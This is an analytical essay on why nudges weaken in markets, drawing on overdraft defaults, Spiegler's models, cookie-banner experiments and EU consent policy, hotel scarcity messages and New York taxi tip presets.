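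The overdraft default did not fail because customers had grown used to it. They were new to it, and many had opted in within months. They still tended to choose the easiest option, but banks had made opting in easier than staying out. The differences between banks also suggest that habituation was not the cause. All of the banks faced the same rule in 2011, and customers at a bank with a 40% opt-in rate had no obvious reason to be more used to the default than customers at a bank with a 10% rate.

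Pausing a nudge or changing its message, the usual remedies for habituation, would not help when a bank is working against the default. The bank would still want the fees and could adapt its marketing to the new wording. Limiting what the bank can earn, as the credit card law did, removes its reason to resist.

Countermeasures also make small trials misleading. A bank has little reason to redesign its forms and retrain its staff to counter a default that researchers are testing on a few hundred customers, but it has a strong reason when the default covers everyone. A default could therefore succeed in a pilot and fail as a national rule, even if customers are just as responsive to defaults as they were in the pilot.

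### A model in which the market reverses a nudge

Spiegler shows that this can happen even when no firm sets out to defeat the nudge. In one of his models, two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Suppose it is worth $100 to each consumer. The market works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses a price of up to $100 and describes it in either a simple or a complicated way.
2. If both descriptions are simple, everyone can compare the prices. If one is complicated, half can. If both are complicated, nobody can.
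3. Consumers who can compare buy from the cheaper firm.
4. Consumers who can't compare stay with their default. For some this is buying nothing, and for others it is one of the two firms, as with a subscription that renews automatically.

The nudge makes buying the default for more people so that more of them get the product, but it also changes which strategies are profitable for the two firms. When almost nobody has a firm as their default, a firm wins customers only if people can compare prices, so both firms use simple descriptions and compete until the price is close to zero. When everyone has a firm as their default, a firm keeps its own customers whenever they can't compare prices. It can then profit from using a complicated description and charging $100. In equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its strategy, each firm does this half the time.

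The results, averaged over all consumers, are:

| Consumers whose default is to buy | Share who buy | Paid to firms | Value left for consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost 100% | Almost $0 | Almost $100 |
| Half | 87.5% | $31 | $56 |
| All | 100% | $75 | $25 |

Suppose half of consumers already have a firm as their default, and researchers run a trial that gives a handful of the others a default firm too, which is too few for the firms to react to. Under Spiegler's formulas, all the switched consumers buy, compared with 75% of those left alone, and the average benefit rises from about $53 to $59. If a regulator then extends the default to everyone, more people buy, as in the trial, but the average benefit falls to $25 because the firms now have less reason to compete.

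Spiegler finds a similar reversal with disclosure. Here the products have two qualities, such as a loan's basic interest rate and its late fees, and consumers notice only the first. Firms compete so hard on it that their profits disappear. A regulator then makes the second quality equally prominent. Each consumer still considers only one quality, but now half look at the first and half at the second. A firm can no longer win everyone by improving a single quality, so competition weakens and the average quality of the products falls by half.

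These results depend heavily on how consumers get confused. If the two price descriptions differ but are equally easy to understand, like monthly and yearly interest rates, consumers in the first model keep $50 on average whatever the default. In another version, where the products differ in two qualities, consumers do better when buying is the default. The models show that a market can reverse a nudge's effect, but not how often it does. Spiegler suggests insurance and magazine subscriptions that renew automatically as a natural application. The first model fits workplace pensions less well, because employers choose the funds, which limits how freely providers can compete for confused savers.

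## Cookie consent banners: the same request on every website

Willis expected websites to undermine privacy defaults as banks had undermined the overdraft default, and cookie consent banners are a test of that prediction. They are also one of the clearest everyday examples of saturation, because thousands of unconnected organisations ask the same person almost the same question.

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep the visitor logged in or store the contents of a shopping basket. Others let advertisers recognise the same person on different sites and record what that person reads and buys. In the European Union, the default is no tracking. The 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires consent for most cookies that a site does not need in order to work. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, that consent must be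 "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and doing nothing does not count as consent (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024, *Data Sharing and Website Competition*).

A company that wants to track people must therefore ask each of them for consent or, as the campaign group noyb puts it, leave them in peace. Most sites with targeted advertising ask. Each site asks separately, so people who refuse on one site still see a banner on the next.

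The law requires sites to ask for consent but leaves them some freedom over how. Sites use three kinds of design to get more people to agree. The first is friction, usually a banner that offers "accept all" on the first screen and puts "reject all" behind a "settings" button. The second is appearance, such as placing "accept" first or turning "reject" grey. The third is wording that makes sharing data sound attractive. Critics call such designs dark patterns, a term Harry Brignull coined for interfaces that manipulate people into doing things they did not intend.

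These designs spread quickly. Farronato and her colleagues cite a survey that found dark patterns on 57.4% of major European sites after 2018, and another that found them on more than 80% of the 10,000 most popular British sites. They also report that 78.5% of banners hid the option to refuse, but they credit that figure to two different studies, so it suggests the practice was very common but may not be exact.

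### Six banners, assigned at random

To find out which banner designs work, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) built a browser extension called Cookie Manager, which replaced a site's own banner with one of theirs or added one if the site had none. Their paper, *Designing Consent*, reports results for 563 American adults whom they recruited online and paid $7.50 each. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, from Facebook to a little-known weather site. They then browsed as usual for a week while the extension continued to show banners on sites that were new to the study.

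Each time a participant reached a new site, the extension showed one of six banners at random. The neutral one showed "settings", "accept all" and "reject all" in the same colour. Two of the others hid an option behind "settings", two changed the order, and one put "accept" first and turned the rest grey. Participants could also close any banner with an X in the corner. The extension passed their answer on to the site's real consent form where there was one, so the choices often had consequences.

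With the neutral banner, people accepted all cookies on 65% of assigned visits and 61% of ordinary ones. The table shows how the other designs changed their choices in ordinary browsing, in percentage points:

| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (share of visits) | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
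| "Accept" first, other options grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject" first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Accept" hidden | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |

Hiding "reject" behind an extra click cut refusals from 14% to under 5% in ordinary browsing (a drop of 9.4 percentage points) and from 24% to about 6% on the assigned sites (17.8 points). The extra click therefore prevented about two thirds to three quarters of refusals. The paper's introduction gives the drops as percentages, not percentage points, which makes the effect look much smaller than it was.

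Order and colour had far smaller effects. Putting "accept" first raised acceptance by 3.8 points in ordinary browsing, and greying out the alternatives did not raise it any more. On the assigned sites, changing the order alone had no reliable effect on acceptance or refusal. Farronato and colleagues did not test persuasive wording, but they cite earlier research in which rewriting the text barely changed choices, presumably because people don't read it.

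The last row of the table helps explain why friction is so effective. No ordinary website hides the "accept" button, so participants had little chance to get used to that design, and it cut acceptance by 70%. Most of those who would have accepted closed the banner instead of looking for the button. An extra click therefore deters people from agreeing as well as refusing, which suggests that friction works because of the effort it requires rather than any message the design conveys.

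It also suggests why friction should lose less of its effect than a message does when every website uses the same nudge. Persuasion knowledge gives people a reason to refuse, but someone who recognises a hidden "reject" button as a trick still has to click through to it. Using the settings menu added about four seconds to each decision, and experience can shorten that only a little.

The experiment is weaker evidence on this point than it first appears, because the participants were American. The United States has no federal law requiring consent banners, and Farronato and colleagues note that most participants normally saw them less often than people do where the law requires them. The results show that friction works on regular internet users who have seen some banners before. After years of seeing them, Europeans might have learned where "reject" is usually hidden, or might be quicker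 to press whatever makes the banner disappear.

People also accepted cookies more often on sites they had heard of, and more often still on sites they normally visited. But hiding the "reject" option did not raise acceptance noticeably more on popular sites than on obscure ones. Acceptance varied more than five times as much from person to person as from site to site.

### Did more banners tire people out?

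Regulators often describe the problem with banners as consent fatigue, where people face so many requests that they stop making real choices. Farronato and colleagues tested this by varying how many banners people saw. During the week of ordinary browsing, they randomly assigned 260 participants to see a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other 303 at most once every 60 minutes. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%, a relative difference of 76%.

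The two groups made almost the same choices:

| | Effect of more frequent banners, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all | +0.9 | 3.7 |
| Reject all | −0.5 | 2.4 |
| Close without choosing | −0.3 | 3.1 |

If fatigue had an effect, the first group should have closed more banners without choosing, but the estimated difference is slightly below zero. Although the researchers call their results precise, the standard error is consistent with a rise in closing of almost 6 percentage points, or about a quarter of the 22% rate for the neutral banner.

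In contrast, people in both groups closed more banners as the week went on. The 2024 draft mentions this prominently, and the 2025 version reports in an appendix that each extra day in the study raised the share who closed a banner by 1.7 percentage points. According to the researchers' model of people's choices, by the third day closing a banner had become more attractive than pressing "reject".

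This trend is harder to interpret because nobody can randomly assign the passage of time. The people who browsed most late in the week may have differed from the rest, so Farronato and colleagues compared each participant's later choices with the same person's earlier ones. The number of days then no longer mattered, but for every ten further sites a participant visited, closing rose by 2.3 points and acceptance fell by 2.0.

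Fatigue would produce this pattern, but the researchers think it more likely that participants lost interest in the study. Someone paid to take part may read the first few banners carefully and then go back to normal habits. Based on the comparison between the two groups, the researchers concluded in the draft that "an exposure-based choice fatigue story does not hold".

A rough calculation shows why that is too strong. Participants visited about 53 sites during the week, so the first group saw roughly 28 banners and the second roughly 16. Ten more sites meant about four more banners, so if banners caused the whole upward trend, each one added about 0.55 points to the chance of closing the next. A typical banner was about the 14th for someone in the first group and the 8th for someone in the second. The first group should then have closed banners more often by

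(14 − 8) × 0.55 ≈ 3.3 points.

With a standard error of 3.1 points, the experiment could easily miss a difference of that size. Even if fatigue caused the whole trend, the results might show no clear difference between the two groups.

The test rules out a large, immediate effect, such as people giving up on choosing once they get four banners a day instead of two, but not fatigue that builds up over years. It also didn't include a group that saw no banners. Everyone had answered about 20 on the assigned sites before the week began, so if people tire within the first dozen, both groups were already tired. Farronato and colleagues suggest that comparing banners on 30% of sites with banners on 100% might have given a different result.

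The test also concerned people's choices overall, not whether hiding "reject" became less effective as banners became more common. Fatigue weakens a reminder because tired people pay less attention to it, but it might strengthen a design that hides "reject" because they are also less willing to open a settings menu. In an early pilot, the researchers found no sign that seeing one design changed how people responded to the next.

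### What closing a banner means

Closing a banner looks like a way to avoid the question, but the site still has to treat it as an answer. In the United States, most sites treat it as permission to track. Among participants, 52.2% thought it meant refusing cookies, 21.7% thought it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure. (The paper swaps the first two shares where it sets out its economic model, so its estimates of what these mistakes cost deserve some caution.)

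The misunderstanding affects many choices because people often close banners. They closed the neutral banner on 22% of ordinary visits, compared with 8% of visits to the assigned sites. Taking beliefs into account, Farronato and colleagues estimated that people meant to refuse cookies about 30% of the time in both settings. In ordinary browsing, only 14% pressed "reject" on the neutral banner. Much of the difference is probably due to people who thought they had refused but were tracked anyway.

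European rules are closer to what the participants assumed, since inaction is not consent under the GDPR. But national regulators disagree about what closing a banner means. France and Luxembourg treat it as a refusal, while Italy and Sweden treat it as indecision. This could matter to a site that wants to ask again on the next visit.

### The cost of being asked

Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner in ordinary browsing. If every one of the 53 sites they visited in a week had shown one, they would have spent

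53 × 7.34 seconds ≈ 6.5 minutes

a week on banners. At the average American wage of $36 an hour, that time is worth about $4.

Each site accounts for only about seven cents of that and pays none of it, so any site that gains anything from asking has a reason to ask. The senders Anderson and de Palma describe keep posting junk mail for much the same reason. The harm to users grows with the number of sites, even if each banner works as well on the fiftieth site as on the first.

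Farronato and colleagues then estimated what users would gain from other systems. They inferred from participants' choices how much each type of person valued accepting or refusing cookies, and how much an extra click deterred them. They converted the results into dollars using the time the click took and participants' incomes. Their model divides people into three types. About 45% nearly always prefer to accept, 18% strongly dislike tracking, and 37% lean towards accepting but are more willing to choose site by site.

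Only the differences between the figures below have a meaning, because the model cannot fix the starting point of the scale:

| System | Value to the average user, dollars a week | Value to users who dislike tracking |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden, closing means yes (usual in the US) | 2.03 | −2.63 |
| Neutral banner, closing means no (the European norm) | 2.58 | 0.91 |
| Neutral banner, closing means yes | 2.65 | −0.12 |
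| The same, and everyone knows what closing means | 2.89 | 0.60 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 5.03 |

Showing "reject" on a banner's first screen is worth about 60 cents a week to the average American user, and much more to someone who dislikes tracking. Letting people choose once in their browser is worth $3.70 more than the best possible banner and $4.60 more than the usual American one. Nearly all of this gain comes from the time saved. The best banner would match the browser setting only if people dealt with it in 0.64 seconds.

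Even users who like to choose site by site are better off, because they value the hours saved more than the ability to make exceptions. Imposing the same answer on everyone, whether yes or no, would also be better on average than the best banner. But users who dislike tracking would be slightly worse off if every site tracked them automatically than they are under the European norm.

Participants' stated preferences are consistent with the model. At the end of the study, 62.4% said they preferred a tool that would answer every banner for them, while 13.4% preferred to answer each one themselves. They valued the tool at about $4 on average.

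The estimate depends on several assumptions. It compares the browser setting with a world in which every site shows a banner. Most Americans don't see that many banners, so they would save less. The estimate also leaves out any irritation beyond the lost time, which would make the saving larger. It treats people's choices as a guide to what is good for them, although few users can know what happens to their data. It excludes the effect on websites' income, and it assumes that nobody would design the browser's question to push people one way, although a company that makes a browser and sells advertising would have an obvious motive to do so.

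### Tools that answer for the user

Many people already use browser extensions to handle cookie banners, without waiting for the law to give them a single choice. Some extensions hide the banners, while others fill them in. AutoConsent, an open-source tool from the search company DuckDuckGo, recognises common consent forms and selects an option automatically. Farronato and colleagues adapted its rules so that their own extension could carry out participants' choices.

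Programs that automatically answer or hide cookie banners reduce both the effort of refusing and the number of requests a person has to deal with. Rejecting cookies through a hidden button takes a person four seconds, but a program can do it almost instantly on site after site. Hiding a banner is riskier than answering it, because websites should not track visitors who leave the banner unanswered in Europe but usually do in the United States.

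Browsers could instead tell each site what the user wants, so the site doesn't need to ask. The first attempt, Do Not Track, appeared more than 15 years ago. Dachwitz (2026) recounts in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that the advertising industry ignored it, and that industry resistance also defeated the European Parliament's attempt in the late 2010s to make a similar signal binding. Germany later created a legal framework for services that manage consent on a user's behalf, but the ministry responsible let sites ignore the services' signals. The German data protection authority has certified only one such service so far.

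Global Privacy Control, the American successor to Do Not Track, has legal force in some places. Farronato and colleagues report that privacy laws in 12 states require companies to respect it. Browsers such as Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo can send it. The technology is much the same as Do Not Track's, so the main difference is that these laws bar companies from ignoring the user's choice.

Automatic tools also make it harder to measure fatigue from a website's own records. As more visitors install them, the site's share of refusals or unanswered banners will rise even if no person has changed how they respond, and an analyst could mistake this for growing irritation. The extension in the experiment avoided part of the problem because it recorded what participants clicked on.

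### The browser signal in European law

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed making such a signal binding throughout the EU as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to European data laws. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, one of the Commission's stated aims was to "limit consent fatigue".

A new Article 88a of the GDPR would have moved the cookie consent rules into that regulation, and a new Article 88b would have required sites to respect preferences that people set in a browser, an operating system or a specialised program. A site would then have had to wait at least six months before asking again. The plan was less sweeping than the single choice in Farronato and colleagues' model. People would still have managed their answers for individual sites, and news media could have kept asking because they depend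 on advertising. In *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, the lawyers Schöttle and Calabro (2025) doubted that the plan would end banners any time soon.

It still met strong opposition. The publisher Bertelsmann argued in its *Digital Omnibus* position paper that the two articles would threaten the funding of digital media and strengthen gatekeepers, the large companies that control access to users. This objection has some force, since browser makers would control the one consent question that mattered. However, Google and other companies that profit from tracking also lobbied against the signal. Among the member states, Germany and France sided with the opponents.

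Supporters of the signal campaigned too. In early June 2026, academics across Europe wrote an open letter in favour of it. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), concerned by reports that governments might drop the signal, called it one of the few measures in the package that would make life simpler for consumers. PPC Land reported that on 18 June a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, deleted Article 88b. In September, noyb's *Open Letter*, from a coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics, urged the EU to "kill the cookie banner".

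They did not persuade the governments. The position that the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 omits both articles and keeps cookie consent under the ePrivacy Directive. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, the text would instead exempt six listed purposes from consent, including counting visitors and measuring advertisements chosen only to match the page. It would also make sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the wait would also apply after someone accepts, though a site that already has consent has little reason to ask. Germany, which thought three months was enough, voted against the text, as did Austria and Estonia.

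None of this is law yet. The Council cannot begin negotiations until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects in February 2027. Parliament could still restore the signal, but its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and its political groups were far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

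The Council's version would do more about repetition than about saturation. Someone who refuses cookies on 100 sites and visits them all regularly could still face 300 banners a year if each site asked as often as the new rule allowed. The longer list of exemptions would let some sites stop asking, mostly those that only count their visitors or show advertisements without tracking. Sites that earn money from tracking would keep their banners, and they have the strongest motive to make refusing difficult.

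## Scarcity messages on hotel booking sites: when people stop believing

Marketers call a hotel site's "only 2 rooms left" a scarcity message. It works mainly by giving people a reason to hurry, so it should lose much of its effect once they stop believing it. A cookie banner with a hidden "reject" button, by contrast, slows down even people who understand the trick. Scarcity messages often appear beside social proof, a statement about what other customers are doing, such as "16 other people viewed this room".

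A true scarcity message helps a buyer decide whether to book a hotel now or keep looking, because the better choice depends partly on whether the room will still be available tomorrow. Courty and Ozel (2019), in *The value of online scarcity signals*, estimated the value of such information using Expedia's notices of how many seats remain on a flight at the posted price. They estimated that a buyer who consults no other public information can raise the expected benefit by up to 8% by using the notices to time the purchase better. For a better-informed buyer, they estimated a gain of 4% to 7%. Some buyers also take a low count as a sign of quality, because it suggests that other people wanted the same thing.

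A false message can hurry people just as a true one does, costs nothing to display and is hard to catch, because someone who books at once never learns whether the room would have been free the next day. But Simon Shaw, the market researcher who wrote the Behavioral Scientist article on nudges losing their power, recalls in *Are people becoming wise to the nudge?* that a hotel that had looked busy when he booked online turned out to be empty.

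### How false messages weaken true ones

In *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, Knapp and Stelzeneder divide the buyer's problem into two steps, judging how credible a message is and then revising a belief accordingly. Cheating by some sites affects both steps, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that the hotel a traveller wants is nearly full on 20% of searches. Honest sites show "only 2 rooms left" on those searches and no others, while dishonest sites show it every time. The traveller can't tell which kind of site this is. If *f* is the share of sites that are dishonest, the chance that a message is true is

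20% / (20% + 80% × *f*).

| Share of sites that are dishonest | Chance that a message is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

When a quarter of sites cheat, half of all scarcity messages are false, because honest sites seldom show one. Travellers learn nothing from the messages if every site cheats.

Suppose that looking at other hotels would save the traveller $10 on average, and that losing this room would cost $25. Booking at once makes sense only if the message has more than a 40% chance of being true, since 40% × $25 is $10. That chance is 50% when 25% of sites cheat, so the traveller books, but it falls to 33% when 50% of them do, so the traveller keeps looking. Honest sites' messages then stop working too, even though their rooms really are running out, and the traveller loses a useful warning.

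The tipping point in this example is 37.5% of sites. Below it, any honest site can win more hurried bookings by starting to cheat, while other sites bear almost all of the damage to credibility. Anderson and de Palma's junk mailers face the same temptation, though they use up people's attention rather than their trust. The damage here depends on how many messages are false, not on how many there are, so if every site were honest, a traveller could see fifty scarcity messages a day and believe them all.

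Real travellers differ in how much they could lose by waiting, so their response would fade gradually instead of stopping at one point. An honest site could also avoid the damage if travellers learned to recognise it as honest, though that is difficult when they rarely discover which messages were false.

### What regulators found

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated six booking sites (Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, ebookers and Trivago) over pressure selling and other practices. It concluded that giving a false impression of a room's popularity could break consumer law, and gave the sites until 1 September 2019 to make changes. The consumer group Which? then checked the sites and found that five of the ten "only X rooms left on our site" claims it examined on Booking.com failed to give an accurate picture (*Booking.com still misleading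 holidaymakers with '1 room left' claims*, 2019). Ten claims are too few to estimate how common the problem was. A claim about rooms "left on our site" can also be literally true while the hotel has plenty of rooms for sale elsewhere.

The Competition and Markets Authority's *Urgency and price reduction claims* (2023) accepts that fairly designed scarcity messages can give shoppers helpful information about current selling conditions. British law has become stricter since 2025 and now treats urgency messages as unfair if they are inaccurate or the seller cannot substantiate them, according to Hotel Management Network's *Hotel practices flagged by the CMA for potential legal breaches*. The holiday company Butlins told customers to book by a certain date and then extended the offer. The advertising regulator ruled this a breach of its code, even though the extension let more people have the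 discount, according to Osborne Clarke's *"From" prices and urgency claims in hotel ads under the ASA's scrutiny*.

In the invented example, if enforcement cut the share of dishonest sites from 50% to 10%, the chance that a message is true would rise from 33% to 71%. Honest sites would benefit only once travellers noticed the change. People who have learned over years to discount these messages may keep doing so long after the messages become accurate.

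### What shoppers said

Shaw's suspicion that people had stopped believing scarcity messages began with an interview. Chris, a 52-year-old testing a client's redesigned website, saw "Only 2 rooms left?" and said, "They don't expect me to believe that do they? You see that everywhere."

To find out whether Chris was unusual, Shaw's consultancy, Trinity McQueen, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,102 British adults in February 2019. Participants imagined booking a hotel in Dunoon, a small Scottish town, for the following week, then read nine real scarcity and social proof claims from an unnamed booking site. According to Behavioral Scientist, 65% saw the claims as sales pressure, 49% said they were likely to distrust the company as a result, and 16% said they believed the claims. About a third picked negative emotions such as contempt or disgust from a list.

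The 16% figure makes disbelief look more widespread than it was. Shaw's slides, whose percentages differ from the article's by about a point, show that 47% called the claims untruthful and 38% were neutral. In the invented example, a traveller who thinks a message has an even chance of being true still hurries, so many of those who were neutral might have hurried too.

The survey also recorded what people said about an imaginary booking, not what they bought. Reading nine claims in a row and then answering questions about them probably makes people more suspicious than glancing at one while choosing a room. No comparison group saw the site without the claims. Nobody had asked the same questions ten years earlier, so the results can't show that trust had fallen. The study covered scarcity claims in only one industry, and it came from a consultancy that advises companies on this subject.

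People are also poor judges of what influences them. In the same survey, 62% said that the way companies present choices did not affect them, and 70% said they tended to ignore advertising. In HackerNoon's *The Psychology of Scarcity Messages*, a product manager describes travel customers who swore in interviews that scarcity messages had no effect on them, while the test data showed otherwise. This account is only an anecdote.

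Later research by Twilio, a company that sells customer-messaging software, found similar hostility. According to Marketing Beat's *Data* (2024), 67% of respondents called such tactics misleading and 65% said they actively avoided brands that used them. If nearly two thirds of shoppers did avoid those brands, few sites could afford to keep the messages. SCL's *CMA publishes letter to businesses about "online redlines"* (2023) reports that 23% of the 3,700 British adults in the CMA's survey had not realised that claims such as "15 mins left of sale" can be false, so most apparently knew. The three surveys asked different questions, so they don't show whether distrust grew between 2019 and 2024.

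### From recognising a tactic to resisting it

Marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described how this kind of learning works in their 1994 persuasion knowledge model. In the model, people use what they know about marketing to work out why a seller is telling them something, then respond in whatever way suits their own goals. Once Chris recognised "only 2 rooms left" as a sales tactic, he learned more from it about the website than about the hotel. Isaac and Calder (2025) report in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that the model has grown in importance since it was published.

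Recognising a tactic doesn't always lead to rejecting it. A traveller may know that a site wants the booking and still be glad of the warning. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis of research on the model, notes that most results link persuasion knowledge to more resistance and less favourable views of the marketer, but that findings vary considerably. Similarly, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers on labels that reveal an article or post was paid for, and found that the labels increased persuasion knowledge and resistance and made the content less credible. But a label identifies the tactic at once, whereas travellers have to work it out over many bookings. Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, found that the relationship between what marketers do and what people learn is not linear, so doubling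 the number of scarcity messages need not double suspicion.

The research closest to booking sites concerns offers with a deadline, such as "40% off for a limited time". In *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail*, Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith (2023) pooled earlier results, ran new experiments, and found that the benefits of deadlines in physical shops may not carry over online, where a deadline makes people more aware that the retailer is trying to persuade them. The American Marketing Association's *Limited time offers are a marketing mainstay but online consumers aren't interested* (2023) goes further, saying that online offers with a deadline tend to do worse than those without. Lamberton's explanation, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why online shoppers aren't falling for exploding deals*, is that online shoppers who dislike a retailer's behaviour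 can look elsewhere without driving to another shop.

Deadlines were more likely to have positive effects when the retailer gave a believable reason outside its control, such as the customer's birthday or a change of season, but these offers still did not consistently beat the same offer without a deadline. This fits persuasion knowledge better than habituation, because people who had got used to deadlines would have no particular reason to respond to one that fell on their birthday.

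### What shoppers did

Scarcity messages look much more effective in records of real purchases than in surveys. In 2017 Qubit, which sells website personalisation software, pooled its clients' experiments, which covered two billion visits and 120 million purchases, mostly in retail and travel. MarketingCharts' *E-Commerce User Journey Analysis Reveals Highest Performing Personalization Techniques* gives the average increases in revenue per visitor as 2.9% for low-stock messages, 2.3% for social proof and 1.5% for urgency messages. Convert's *Meta-Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, which describes urgency messages as countdown timers, adds that changes to a site's appearance made far less difference. Qubit had a commercial interest in the result, although the accounting firm PwC had checked its method.

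Qubit's figures and Shaw's can both be right. If only the 16% who believed the claims responded, and they normally spend as much as everyone else, they would need to spend

2.9% / 16% ≈ 18% more

to produce the whole increase. A site can profit from a message that most of its visitors distrust, as long as the rest don't leave. An experiment lasting a few weeks would also miss customers who finish this booking but use another site next year.

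A retailer whose messages were true saw larger effects. *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* analysed the 2014 sales of a company that sold discounted brands for a few days at a time. Its website showed how many units of a product were left only once stock fell to five. The researchers matched 8,691 products that reached this point with similar products that had not, and found that the notice raised hourly sales by 13.6%. It also made buyers more likely to regret the purchase, as the share of items returned rose by 17%. Sales minus returns still rose by 12.5%.

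The notices worked better when more of the products on sale carried one. The researchers attributed this to shoppers overlooking the notices when they were rare. Congestion would have the opposite effect, but the result fits the invented example, in which true messages don't damage one another. The comparison was not randomised, though, and it probably overstates the gain. The matched products came from the same sale, so if a notice led a shopper to buy a red shirt instead of a blue one, it raised sales in one group and lowered them in the other. Qubit's measure avoids this problem because it counts everything a visitor spends.

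Other retailers have had less success with scarcity messages. UCLA Anderson Review's *Inventory Scarcity Messages in Online Retailing Can Backfire* reports that Park, Rabinovich and colleagues compared an online retailer's sales before and after it listed products as running low, and found that the message could reduce sales in ordinary retail. A customer who wants a dozen of something will go elsewhere on learning that six are left, so distrust need not be the reason. NYU Stern's *Only One Left at this Price!* describes a randomised field experiment by Ghose and colleagues, which compared pressure messages like the one in its title with messages that help customers choose, such as advice on size. The pressure messages led to slightly more sales at first, but the helpful messages also led to strong sales and few returns.

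The most recent field evidence comes from eBay, which shows shoppers short notes about an item's popularity or availability. Mandelbrod, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal signals assignment for eBay View Item page*, found that replacing one note with another changed the share of shoppers who took an action, such as buying or bidding, by only about one in 10,000. Measuring such small differences reliably took around 100 million page views. Choosing the notes with a statistical model still raised additions to the shopping basket by 0.36%. The researchers compared notes with one another and not with showing no note, so their results don't show how much the notes achieve overall. But the choice of note would make no difference if shoppers had come to ignore them all.

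None of these studies repeated the same test on the same site over several years, so none could show the effect wearing off. The nearest substitute is *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, a meta-analysis by Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022) of 416 effects from about 50 years of research. Scarcity raised people's stated intention to buy by 0.31 standard deviations, and the effect was no smaller in recent studies than in old ones. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of 0.01 standard deviations a year, which would remove about two thirds of the effect over 20 years. Most of the participants were students making hypothetical choices, and they had less reason to distrust a researcher's product description than they would a booking site. Barton and colleagues also did not adjust the average for publication bias. When Maier and colleagues made that correction to the data on nudges,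 most of the apparent effect disappeared.

### The comparison with antibiotics

Shaw raised the comparison with antibiotic resistance as a question and did not test it. For hotel websites to weaken a hospital's "only 3 appointments left this week" message, patients would have to distrust the tactic itself, not just the companies that abused it, and see the hospital's message as the same tactic. A resistant strain of bacteria stays resistant when it spreads to another hospital, but a person who disbelieves a booking site can still trust a nurse.

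Shaw's own study suggests that people do distinguish between uses of social proof. Earlier in the survey, participants had imagined sponsoring a friend's charity run. They offered £8.46 on average if the fundraising page showed small donations from other people, and £17.52 if it showed larger ones. The gap was wider among the 196 people who had heard of behavioural economics. The public distrusted hotel sites' claims about other customers but was evidently still influenced by other donors. This is evidence that the distrust did not carry over completely, but it may have carried over partly, since nobody knows how wide the gap would have been if booking sites had never used social proof.

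The experiments on deadlines support this, because a believable reason made a familiar tactic more acceptable. A public health service usually has an obvious reason for urgency and nothing to sell. The risk should be greater for a private clinic or a charity appeal, where the recipient can suspect a commercial motive, and for any sender that copies the booking sites' wording. An experiment could test this by showing randomly chosen people a series of hotel claims that turn out to be false, then measuring whether they respond less to a true message about clinic appointments. It would measure only what people learn in an afternoon, not over years as Chris did.

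## Tip screens: resentment of suggested amounts

Many Americans resent tip screens much as British travellers resent "only 2 rooms left" messages. When a customer pays by card, the screen offers preset tips, such as 15%, 20% and 25% of the bill, usually with buttons for another amount or no tip. Customers who could once walk past a tip jar without deciding whether to tip now have to press a button before the payment goes through.

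Researchers usually call these preset amounts defaults, although the customer has to choose something, unlike in automatic pension enrolment. Presets make some amounts easier to give than others and suggest what is normal.

All New York taxis had card machines by the end of August 2008. Square and other technology companies then brought tip menus to small shops and large chains, according to *The Economic Value of Norm Conformity and Menu-Opt-Out Costs* (Donkor, 2021). Starbucks agreed in 2012 to invest $25 million in Square and moved its tills to Square's system.

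### Raising the presets in New York taxis

The best-known study of presets is Haggag and Paci's *Default Tips* (2014), which used records of more than 13 million New York taxi rides. Screens made by Verifone suggested $2, $3 or $4 on fares under $15, and 20%, 25% or 30% on higher fares. When the fare reached $15, the lowest suggestion jumped from $2 to $3 and the highest from $4 to $4.50. Riders just below and just above $15 should otherwise be alike, so a sudden change in tips at that point must come from the suggested amounts. Haggag and Paci found that the suggestions had a large effect on tips.

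They also compared Verifone with its rival, Creative Mobile Technologies (CMT), which suggested 15%, 20% or 25%. To make the riders comparable, they looked at about 100,000 trips over $15 from the area around LaGuardia Airport, where passengers have little control over which cab comes next. Tips were larger by 0.7% of the fare in cabs with Verifone's higher presets, compared with an average tip of 18.7%. But the share of riders who left no tip on their card was also 2.8 percentage points higher, a big difference given the average of 3.9%. Haggag and Paci suggested that "there may be a backlash to defaults that exceed certain thresholds".

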